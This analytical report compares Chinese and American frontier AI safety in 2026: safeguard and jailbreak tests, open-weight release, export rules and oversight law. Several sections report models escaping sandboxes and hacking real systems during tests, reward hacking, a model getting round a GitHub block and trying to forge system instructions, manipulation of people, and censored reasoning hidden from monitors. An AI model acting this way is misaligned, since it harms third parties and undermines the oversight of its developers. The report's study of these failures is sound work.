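Concordia AI also monitors models from 15 developers around the world. In May, its newsletter AI Safety in China (2026) reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. The data covers American models too, so these trends are not evidence that China in particular is getting worse.

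The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks in February, according to AI Safety in China. CAICT invites companies to register for its assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A state-affiliated think tank has found that most coding models lack adequate safeguards against misuse for hacking. The same think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger was not close, AI Safety in China reports.

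Chinese companies have started to do more safety work themselves. In October ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, set up a department to work on alignment and prepare for dangerous capabilities. The department has absorbed the existing responsible-AI team and some of the people who worked on chat models, and its head reports directly to the head of Seed (Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*). Chinese developers had previously treated this work mostly as part of corporate compliance. Seed wants to hire ten more researchers and has promised the department computing resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams (The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*). If Seed keeps that promise, the computing resources will matter more than the ten hires. Chinese media called the department the first of its kind at a Chinese frontier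 developer, though the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had already given Z.ai and Alibaba some credit for their safety teams.

That month Moonshot announced that it had weakened the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing hacking-related material from its training data. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, while a version without the change scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Kimi K3.1 Pro still hacked better than the previous Kimi model.

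Developers' promises are a poor guide to how they test and safeguard their models. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, developers from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that a year later none of the Chinese signatories had met their commitments, and that compliance was patchy elsewhere too. DeepSeek did not join a second round of commitments that Chinese companies made among themselves.

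### How well the safeguards work

In the most quoted comparison of safeguards, CAISI gave models overtly malicious requests along with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's safeguards. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests and American models with 8%. R1-0528 dates from May 2025, but later Chinese models have shown similar weaknesses. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) requests far more often than American frontier models.

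Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better in some respects. CAISI gave it 30 plainly malicious requests for help with hacking, then repeated them with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreak often made its answers less useful. CAISI also tried 31 public methods of hijacking an AI agent, which use hidden instructions in an email or document to turn the agent against its user, and none worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other Chinese models, but not for as long as American ones.

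But GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks, with no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in CAISI's safeguard tests, Kimi K2.6 and the newer DeepSeek model, V4, but much more often than the American models.

CAISI tested the two countries' models under different conditions. The Chinese models had only the safeguards that their developers had trained into them. The American models also had outside filters, which block dangerous requests before they reach the model and dangerous answers before they reach the user. A malicious user would face the same conditions, since anyone who downloads a Chinese model can run it without filters and can even remove its trained safeguards. But the results don't show how careful Z.ai is with its own online service, which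 CAISI did not test, or how much of the American advantage would remain without the filters.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is more capable and so more of a concern. In an assessment that covered only hacking, UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from developing attacks or breaking into a simulated network. In one attempt out of ten, it completed the whole attack on a small, poorly defended company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two best publicly available American models did so in six and seven attempts out of ten, but the testers ran them without the filters that their developers add to try to prevent such use.

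Government test results for Chinese models have often come late. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the Commerce Department held the results for months. The assessment of K3 came out seven days after the model did.

These tests mainly measure protection against misuse, such as by terrorists or criminals. They reveal much less about misalignment, because a model that refuses to discuss viruses could still pursue its own aims when running an AI laboratory, and one that answers every question could be perfectly obedient. DeepSeek's 94% is therefore a reason to expect more harm from misuse if China leads, but only an indirect reason to expect loss of control.

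### Country, budget or distance from the frontier

Chinese developers may test less because their models have been less dangerous. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argues that China gained influence at little risk by giving away models that trailed the frontier. It predicted in July that Chinese developers would stop giving models away once they became dangerous, probably within six months, because Beijing does not want to arm hackers either. Moonshot's changes to K3.1 Pro and Z.ai's delay in publishing GLM-5.3's parameters partly fit the prediction, although Moonshot still planned to publish K3.1 Pro.

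A fairer comparison would match the developers by capability instead of by date. CAISI rated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. OpenAI had published a safety framework two years before that release, while Z.ai still had not published one in the summer of 2026. Z.ai's six-month lag in capability can't explain why it is more than two years behind on safety policy.

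Chinese developers could still be testing less partly because they are behind. They can see that an American model with similar abilities has been in use for months without a catastrophe, so they learn less from testing their own. If they took the lead, they would lose that reassurance and have to discover new dangers themselves, with less practice than the Americans have. The prospect of leading might also push them to prepare.

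Limited resources are another possible explanation. DeepSeek's founder told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. A company with 8% of the chips it wants will hesitate to use them on safety experiments. DeepSeek also has far fewer employees than Anthropic. But a handful of people can write a safety framework, and Alibaba and ByteDance are rich. xAI is also rich, but the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

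Differences between countries seem to matter most for disclosure. Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, and claimed to list only flaws that were already public. It then took the list down and said future findings would go through state databases (Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*). An American developer can publish more even when its government shows little interest.

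It is hard to separate a country's influence on how carefully a company works from the influence of the company's own culture. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employed many people who worried about losing control of AI long before it was a practical problem. xAI operates under the same laws but behaves differently. An American lead would therefore mean better safety practice mainly if one of those three companies held it. That is likely at present, but a policy that favours American companies in general would also help xAI.

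### American models that broke out of their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI was running the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to keep a model away from the internet and other computers. The models were looking for a way to complete their task and got out through an internal software tool that had internet access. Hugging Face told the public about the break-in before OpenAI did.

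OpenAI blamed reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a high score. The standard example is from 2016, when researchers at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, trained an agent to score points in a boat-racing game, expecting that this would make it finish the race. The agent instead circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets over and over. For a model with the skills of a professional hacker, breaking into someone else's server may be the quickest way to a good score if the answers to its test are stored there.

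Anthropic's Claude agent tried to manipulate people during a hacking test that the British government had permitted. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) put this incident and two others involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at the second level of its scale for loss of control. In all three, the models had acted against real systems without specific permission.

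Anthropic separately disclosed four cases between July and September in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models disregarded evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during a test, and in September Google confirmed that Gemini had entered real companies' systems.

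Chinese developers have described the same tendencies in their models. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reviewed the technical papers they published in 2026. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems during early testing. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek reported agents that used their network access to look for answers online. After DeepSeek blocked GitHub, a code-sharing site, its model found another way to reach the site. The model also tried to forge official system instructions.

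*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its October model, describes one developer's response to reward hacking. Some agents asked to repair faulty software looked up the published fix instead, and one installed a later version of the program and copied from that. Xiaomi added examples of good behaviour midway through training, removed easy ways to cheat from the practice tasks, and checked for cheating throughout. A team at Alibaba doubts that such measures can eliminate reward hacking, which it called "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective".

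None of the Chinese papers describes a model that broke through a properly secured sandbox or attacked another organisation. Chinese models may have been too weak to do so, or their developers may have been luckier or more careful. The developers may also have had such incidents and not disclosed them. If they had five, each with a 20% chance of becoming public, the chance that none would have become public is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If each had an 80% chance, it would be about 0.03%.

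These percentages are invented, but the first is plausible. China requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and Colville expects any public disclosure to depend on the company and on Party leaders. American companies have no general federal duty to tell the public either, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have published a good deal. A foreign victim of a Chinese model could still speak up, as Hugging Face did, so if there had been many attacks abroad, it would be harder to explain why none had become public.

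### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train more capable models without adequate safety measures in place, even if competitors carried on. In February 2026, it replaced this in version 3.0 with a promise to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors were doing. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their promises to stop, according to the Future of Life Institute. One of its reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

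The race model partly justifies the change, because a company with close rivals can lose its lead by slowing down alone. But if every company waits for the others to stop, none will. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they would support a pause if several companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could check. They have not defined what would start or end such a pause, or who would decide.

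Anthropic's delay to its next model in November shows that it will still slow down on its own, for at least a few weeks. But it gave up a rule that outsiders could hold it to when slowing down became expensive. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba never had such a rule. American developers are now only slightly ahead of Chinese ones on promises to pause, because the Americans have weakened theirs.

### Whether good paperwork has meant safe models

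OpenAI got the best marks of the nine companies for risk assessment, based on evidence gathered weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face. The three companies at the top of the index all had models that broke into real systems during tests. Those companies have the most capable models, and only a very capable model can break into another company. They also run more of the tests in which the accidents happened, so the pattern doesn't mean that safety frameworks cause accidents.

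Frameworks and system cards focus on what happens when a model reaches the public, but these accidents happened before release or inside the company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad use within the company. The reviewers found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. With recursive self-improvement, a developer's most dangerous model might be one it never releases, so protections that begin at release would not cover it.

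It would be better to compare the countries by testing their models in the same sandbox. Alibaba did roughly that in September, when it tested its Qwen3.8 against models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Colville reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave the sandbox to look for answers, and that Qwen3.8 also tried. Alibaba had an interest in making a rival look bad, but not in reporting its own model's attempts. It did not measure whether any attempt succeeded.

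This is one of the few results that bear directly on loss of control, and it favours the American models. But it comes from one test of one kind of behaviour, and the American companies' better training did not prevent real break-ins. When a safety start-up gave Kimi K3 a sandbox that accidentally allowed access to a few websites, the model also went straight to GitHub. Developers in both countries seem to have the same unsolved problem, and the Americans have put more work into it.

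The grades for existential safety support a similar reading. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ and Google DeepMind a D, while every other company got an F. The reviewers thought even these three companies had no explicit strategy for controlling superhuman AI, and scored higher mostly because of their research record and their support for outside researchers. That research may prove valuable, but a Chinese developer in the lead could also use whatever the companies publish.

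How much a developer's care should change an estimate of p, the chance of losing control, depends on how much risk current methods can remove. To use invented figures, suppose p is 40% with a careless leader. Careful testing and training would lower it to 20% if they could halve the risk, but only to 36% if they could remove a tenth of it. People who agree that Anthropic is more careful than DeepSeek can therefore disagree about how much that matters.

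### Whether censorship teaches models to deceive

Chinese models have to follow the Party's line on sensitive subjects, and some people fear that this makes them better at lying in general. Pre-training text includes accounts of events that Beijing would like people to forget, and the developer then rewards the model for answers that omit or misdescribe them. The model might learn only to avoid certain topics, or it might learn more broadly to contradict its own knowledge whenever the truth would bring less reward. A model with that broader habit could hide its aims from the people who test it.

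Censorship gives a model practice at deception when the model falsely claims ignorance or gives answers that sound complete but leave out what it knows. Chinese rules require chatbots to refuse at least 95% of test questions likely to produce forbidden answers before launch, and at least 96% of the training material must count as safe, according to the Kyrgyz news agency 24.KG's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. A model that never learned about an event isn't lying when it says it knows nothing about it. A model that openly refuses to discuss the event isn't lying either, just as an American model isn't lying when it refuses to explain how to make drugs.

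There is some evidence that DeepSeek's models do this. They write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers who audited them found that politically sensitive material often appeared in the reasoning but was left out of the final answer or toned down. One user who asked about the Tiananmen Square protests reported that the model claimed to have no "verified" information and, when pressed, tried to change the subject.

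So far, though, tests have not consistently found that Chinese models deceive more than American ones. In one recent comparison of open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5 had the lowest deception rate, 14.5%. The only American models tested, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B, had rates of 46.8% and 58.7%. Other studies have found Chinese models more willing to lie, so the results may depend on which models and situations the researchers choose.

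Being willing to lie is also different from being good at it. Another group of researchers had older models play LieCraft, a game in which players have hidden roles and some must deceive the others. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was the best deceiver, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4o and then Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. But more capable models tend to be better at most things, including lying, so Qwen may have done worse because it was weaker overall. That would hide any extra skill at lying that censorship had given it.

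Suppose that, on general ability alone, a Chinese model would score 50 points in the game and an American model 65. If censorship training added five points to the Chinese model's score, it would still score ten points lower. To detect this effect, researchers would need to train one copy of a model to censor and another to answer the same questions honestly, then test both on deception unrelated to politics. Comparing finished products from different companies can't separate the effect of censorship from the many other differences in their training.

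DeepSeek's reasoning shows what the answer leaves out, which is reassuring in one way because a developer could use such reasoning to catch a model that was hiding something more serious. However, some of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers doubt that written reasoning reliably reflects how a model reaches its answers. The danger would grow if developers also began to censor the reasoning, which they have a motive to do because users can often read it. A model trained this way would learn to keep forbidden thoughts out of the text its monitors read, a skill that could also help a misaligned model avoid detection.

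## What changes if the leading model is free to download

Most of the leading Chinese developers publish their models' trained parameters, also called weights, while the leading American developers mostly keep theirs private and sell access. If both practices continued and China took the lead, anyone could download the world's most capable AI.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

A model learns to refuse requests during training, and its weights store that behavior. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further on examples in which it complies, using far less computing power than the original training took. This is why Anthropic considers a published model's safeguards removable, however good they are.

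A developer can try to weaken the dangerous ability before release, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent also reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing hacking material from a model's training was a good balance between cost and effectiveness but not a complete solution. But the same knowledge has good and bad uses. According to Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, doctors can't learn to treat poisonings without learning how to poison. Similarly, a model that can find and repair flaws in software can also find them for an attacker.

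A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, but it can't do this when people run the model themselves. In practice many people can't, because running the best open models at full capacity takes millions of dollars' worth of hardware (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Most users would have to rent a copy from a hosting company, which could do some monitoring. But that protection is weak against a hostile government or a rich criminal group, and it shrinks as hardware gets cheaper.

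Publishing a model is also irreversible. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a testing environment at UK AISI, though it did not try to break into other companies' websites. Moonshot can fix the problem in later models but not in the copies people have already downloaded. This could be the most serious drawback of publishing a transformative model. If a developer discovered after release that its model had aims of its own, it could warn people but could not switch the model off. A company with a closed model could switch it off by shutting down its service, provided nobody had stolen the weights and the model had not copied itself elsewhere.

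Rivals also get the model immediately. In the race model, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the follower's enmity. Publishing shrinks the lead, but it may also reduce enmity, since a follower that receives a copy has less to fear from losing. Suppose the leader starts with a lead of 0.4 and the follower's enmity is 1, which allows a safety level of 0.4. If publishing cuts the lead to 0.1 and the enmity to 0.5, the safety level drops to 0.2. Enmity would have to fall below 0.25 before publishing allowed the leader to take more care. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a large loss of lead requires a large drop in enmity to offset it.

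### What everyone else gains

Researchers who have a model's weights can study its internal workings as well as its answers, without the developer's permission. The files released with a model can also reveal its origins. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched what was then Japan's largest model, partly with government money. People who looked at its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek's V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. But Chinese developers usually keep their training data and training code private, so outsiders can't see how a model was trained.

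Users of a downloaded model don't depend on the company that made it or on that company's government. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No government could have caused that shutdown if users had already been running the models on their own computers.

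Open models also spread power, though unevenly. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen, and so is another model that the Japanese government helped fund. These countries have AI they could not easily have built from scratch, and nobody can take it back. But to get the next version, they need a Chinese company to publish it. They also need chips to run these models. If a Chinese developer published a transformative model, American companies could run perhaps ten times as many copies as Chinese companies, because they have more compute. Smaller countries could run very few.

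Downloadable models also help defenders. Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, whose partners include Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike, argues that security teams need AI they can inspect, adapt and run on their own systems. Nvidia also sells the chips this AI would run on, as Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*.

### Misuse of open and closed models in 2026

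In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that capable open-source models probably made it easier to build AI tools for both attack and defence. In November 2026 it reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. The attackers combined software designed for testing a network's defences with cheap open models, or with access to other models bought from illegal resellers (Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*). Some attacks broke into systems or knocked services offline.

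The agents used ordinary methods, looking for systems exposed to the internet and trying lists of weak passwords, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. They did not use newly discovered flaws, but they made attacks faster, since an agent can find in minutes a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years. Some of the testing software is also free to download, so open models alone can't account for the rise in attacks.

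In October, CrowdStrike researchers said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Underground markets also sell AI-powered hacking services and models with their safeguards removed, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026).

Attackers also misuse closed American models, sometimes with more skill. In a summary of Anthropic's report on a year of misuse, the law firm Mishcon de Reya describes a state-sponsored group that connected Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to outside tools so that it could carry out attacks by itself. The firm adds that Anthropic can see only how people use its own models, and that the most capable attackers may choose open ones to avoid being watched.

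Counts of known incidents are a poor way to compare open and closed models, because Anthropic can find abuse in its records and stop it, while abuse of a downloaded model usually comes to light only when a victim or a security company notices. The evidence from 2026 suggests that open models make attacks cheaper and harder to trace. It doesn't show that closed models are safe, or that open ones have yet caused a disaster that closed ones would have prevented.

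That record also comes from a period when open models trailed closed ones by several months, which gave defenders a head start. After Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. When an open model later reaches the same level, defenders will already have fixed many of the flaws it could exploit. The same open model would be more dangerous if it were the first to reach that level, because attackers and defenders would get it on the same day.

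The same reasoning applies more strongly to biology, where there may be no equivalent of a quick software fix. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, would be enough to do real harm.

### Why Chinese companies publish

Companies behind the frontier have benefited from releasing their models openly. Publishing their weights earned them trust and users around the world, though they gave up some revenue, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Webster adds that DeepSeek's success showed start-ups how an open release could attract investors and staff. Outside developers also improve open models for free, as Yoon pointed out in *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models* (early 2025).

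Chinese companies also lack the chips to serve everyone who wants their models. Less than two days after launching Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had nearly exhausted its capacity, NDTV reported. If people run the model on their own hardware, Moonshot doesn't have to supply the chips.

Most of these reasons to release models for free would weaken if a Chinese company took the lead. The best model in the world would get attention even if it weren't free, and its owner could charge a lot for access. The company would still be short of chips, but it could raise its prices or keep the model for its own research.

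Some Chinese companies have already moved away from open release. ByteDance keeps its best models closed. In the spring of 2026, Alibaba withheld its top model for the first time, apparently for business reasons, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. In July it said it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8 Max, but its next flagship, Qwen 4, is closed. Still, the strongest Chinese model in November, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was also the strongest open-weight model anywhere, so Anthropic goes too far when it reads such decisions as a sign that Chinese developers in general are moving away from openness.

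The companies that have closed their best models have big businesses, including cloud services through which they can sell access. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have less to sell and a greater need for the attention that publishing a model brings. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, so even if the leading one stopped publishing, a rival might release something similar a few months later.

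### What Beijing allows

In July, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness". Webster thinks listeners who took this as Beijing's commitment to open models misread him, because in the same speech Xi asked for AI to be secure and controllable and for better protection against loss of control. Beijing could stop a release if it wanted to. Since it let companies publish DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, it presumably didn't consider the risks unacceptable.

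Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would turn the Chinese government against freely downloadable models. The government already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach large numbers of people, and running a top model privately is expensive. Webster thinks hacking attacks on Chinese targets are more likely to change the government's position.

By then the Commerce Ministry had spent a month discussing limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to a Reuters story summarised in The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. On October 16 it published draft export rules with the Ministry of Science and Technology. They would require a licence to export the weights of any model that meets one of three conditions, which Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out:

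- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities.

ChinaTalk found that no Chinese model released by October 20 had reached the first threshold, and that the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that amount. Four models passed the second threshold, including Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. The ranking condition is vague because the draft doesn't name a ranking, but it would certainly cover a Chinese model in first place.

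The draft would also ban exports of some AI technology for writing malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure. Ding and Anderson link the recent cuts in models' hacking ability to this proposal and to other warnings from Beijing. But at least one company, Z.ai, had started earlier. It was reviewing GLM-5.3's security before it published the weights in August.

For now, the rules look more like a way to monitor open releases than to prevent them. They exempt technology that is already public, and the ministry promises automatic licences for companies that want to publish restricted models. Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies. Within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and foreign licensing deals, according to a state media account relayed in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

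In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Colville nevertheless sees the licences as leverage that officials could later use to delay or block a release. China has no established procedure for automatic licences on technology, though automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. A company can let foreigners use a restricted model over the internet without a licence, which gives it a small extra reason to keep the weights in China. The rules were still a proposal as of December 3, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

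Beijing's past behaviour suggests it would use that leverage if China took the lead. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that the Party favours growth when it feels technologically weak and reasserts control when it feels strong. The Party would also have an obvious motive, because publishing the leading model would give it to American companies with far more chips.

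### What Washington allows

The White House's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open models. Nobody knows whether the government would let a company publish the most capable model in the world, because the leading companies haven't tried. The June order against Anthropic suggests that it might not. Officials who thought foreigners needed a licence just to use Mythos 5 would probably not have let Anthropic post the model's weights online. The Commerce Department withdrew the order within a month, according to a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen government, so it didn't become settled policy.

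The United States has also issued an export rule on weights. The January 2025 rule used the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which first appeared in a 2023 American executive order, and Washington rescinded the rule four months later. In 2026, debate in Washington was mostly about whether to restrict the use of Chinese models, but such restrictions would not stop people in other countries from downloading them.

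### Country or place in the race

American companies publish models too. Meta released its Llama models openly, and in 2024 the People's Liberation Army was reported to be using a version of one. Meta's terms forbade this, but the company had no way to enforce them, according to The Diplomat's *Is China Waking up to the Dangers of AI?* (2024). More recently, the American start-up Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, which Tom's Hardware reports performs about as well as one of Alibaba's smaller open models. In both countries, publishing appeals most to companies that need users, and companies that can sell access to a top model tend to keep it closed.

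Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the companies' positions in the race and the businesses they run. The chip shortage is specific to China, though American policy partly caused it. Beijing also values open models as a way to win influence abroad, but it can promote older models for that purpose and hold back the newest.

This greatly reduces how much open release should count against a Chinese lead. As an invented example, suppose publishing a transformative model would raise p, the chance of losing control, by 15 percentage points. If publication were certain under a Chinese lead, the full 15 points would count against it. If the chance of publication were one in five, the expected increase in p would be only three points. Under an American lead with a one-in-twenty chance of publication, it would be a little under one point, so the gap between the two countries would be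 about two points.

A start-up that took the lead unexpectedly would be the most likely exception. DeepSeek or Moonshot might publish a model out of habit before anyone, including the company's own staff, understood what it could do. Beijing's registration rule would give officials some notice, but they have promised to approve open releases almost immediately, and they would have only one chance to stop the release.

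## Whether each government could see danger and stop a project

Suppose a company is using an unreleased model for AI research, and the model copies itself to a server it has no permission to use. Before a government can halt the project, someone has to notice what happened and report it, an official has to understand that it is serious, and someone with enough authority has to order the work to stop.

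A careful company would stop a dangerous project on its own, so the government matters most when a company misses the danger, or sees it and continues because a rival is close behind.

### Chinese rules and what they leave out

China has more binding national rules on AI than the United States does, but most of them govern what companies offer the public. The oldest created an algorithm registry, and since March 2022 a company whose recommendation algorithm could shape public opinion or mobilise people has had to file details of it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the public a chatbot or image generator with the same potential has also had to pass a security assessment. Officials test the model before it launches, so the filing works much like a licence.

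A Chinese standards committee published the standard for these assessments in 2024. It lists 31 risks, most of which are kinds of forbidden or harmful content, such as attacks on the political system, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It mentions deception and self-replication only as long-term risks to keep in mind. A model could pass the tests for all 31 risks and still be able to hack its way out of a sandbox.

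The 2023 rules also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so the research model in the example would need no filing. This is a large gap if companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

Later rules have not closed this gap. Since September 2025, services have had to label AI-generated text, pictures, audio and video, visibly and in the file's metadata. Labels may help people recognise fakes, but they do not address what a model can do. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. It provides for state support for research and computing centres, better ethical rules and closer monitoring of risks, but does not specify which dangerous abilities companies must test for.

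Chinese officials have considered the risk of losing control of AI. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the standards committee released in September 2025, lists preventing this as a principle and recommends that people keep the final say at key points. It also warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But the framework is guidance, so companies are not legally required to follow it.

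Two other sets of rules require companies to disclose more about what happens inside them. Ethics rules from 2023 require outside experts to review research on a short list of sensitive technologies, including highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health. Officials could interpret that category broadly enough to include an AI that does research. Since November 2025, companies have also had to report major cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours, which would probably include an agent breaking into another company's network but probably not a model that only deceived its own developers.

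The draft export rules of October 2026 come closest to controlling capability directly, because they would apply to models above a certain size or amount of training. But they would restrict sending a model's weights abroad, so a company could still train and use the same model at home.

### What American companies have promised Washington

No federal law requires an American company to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. The main substitute is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29. It calls for each company to have controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives their reports. The controls apply during training as well as after release, according to Infosecurity Magazine. So on paper, the accord covers research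 models, which China's filing rules leave out.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3 the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. They also promised to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and said they would "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, as Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

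The accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company chooses its own auditor, who reports to the company's board, so an alarming finding might not go beyond the board. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

US officials see some models before the public does. Under a June executive order, companies can voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before release. The White House finished its testing framework in August but has kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and notes that it is unclear which models it covers.

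The US government has considerable informal power. In July, officials began deciding which organisations could use new frontier models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. They also asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which carries CNBC's reporting. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

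These arrangements mostly control who gets a finished model. MIRI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, argues in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, its analysis of one Senate proposal, that without a duty to disclose, the government can't be confident it knows what companies have built before they release it. American officials can therefore miss unreleased models much as Chinese officials can, though the cause in the United States is the lack of a disclosure law and the cause in China is how the law defines a service.

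### State laws

California has partly filled the gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which neither national government requires. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger.

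The law defines such incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model counts if it raises the risk of a catastrophe, unless a test was designed to provoke the deception. Many of 2026's break-ins hurt nobody and happened during tests, so they might not have qualified. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions.

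New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires companies to report an incident within 72 hours. Illinois passed a frontier AI safety bill in the spring of 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. These laws have survived partly because they require little that leading companies weren't already doing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that modest state bills became law while the strictest ones failed. California's governor vetoed one of those strict bills in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

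### The bills before Congress

By December 2026 Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The bills differ in who would look for the danger.

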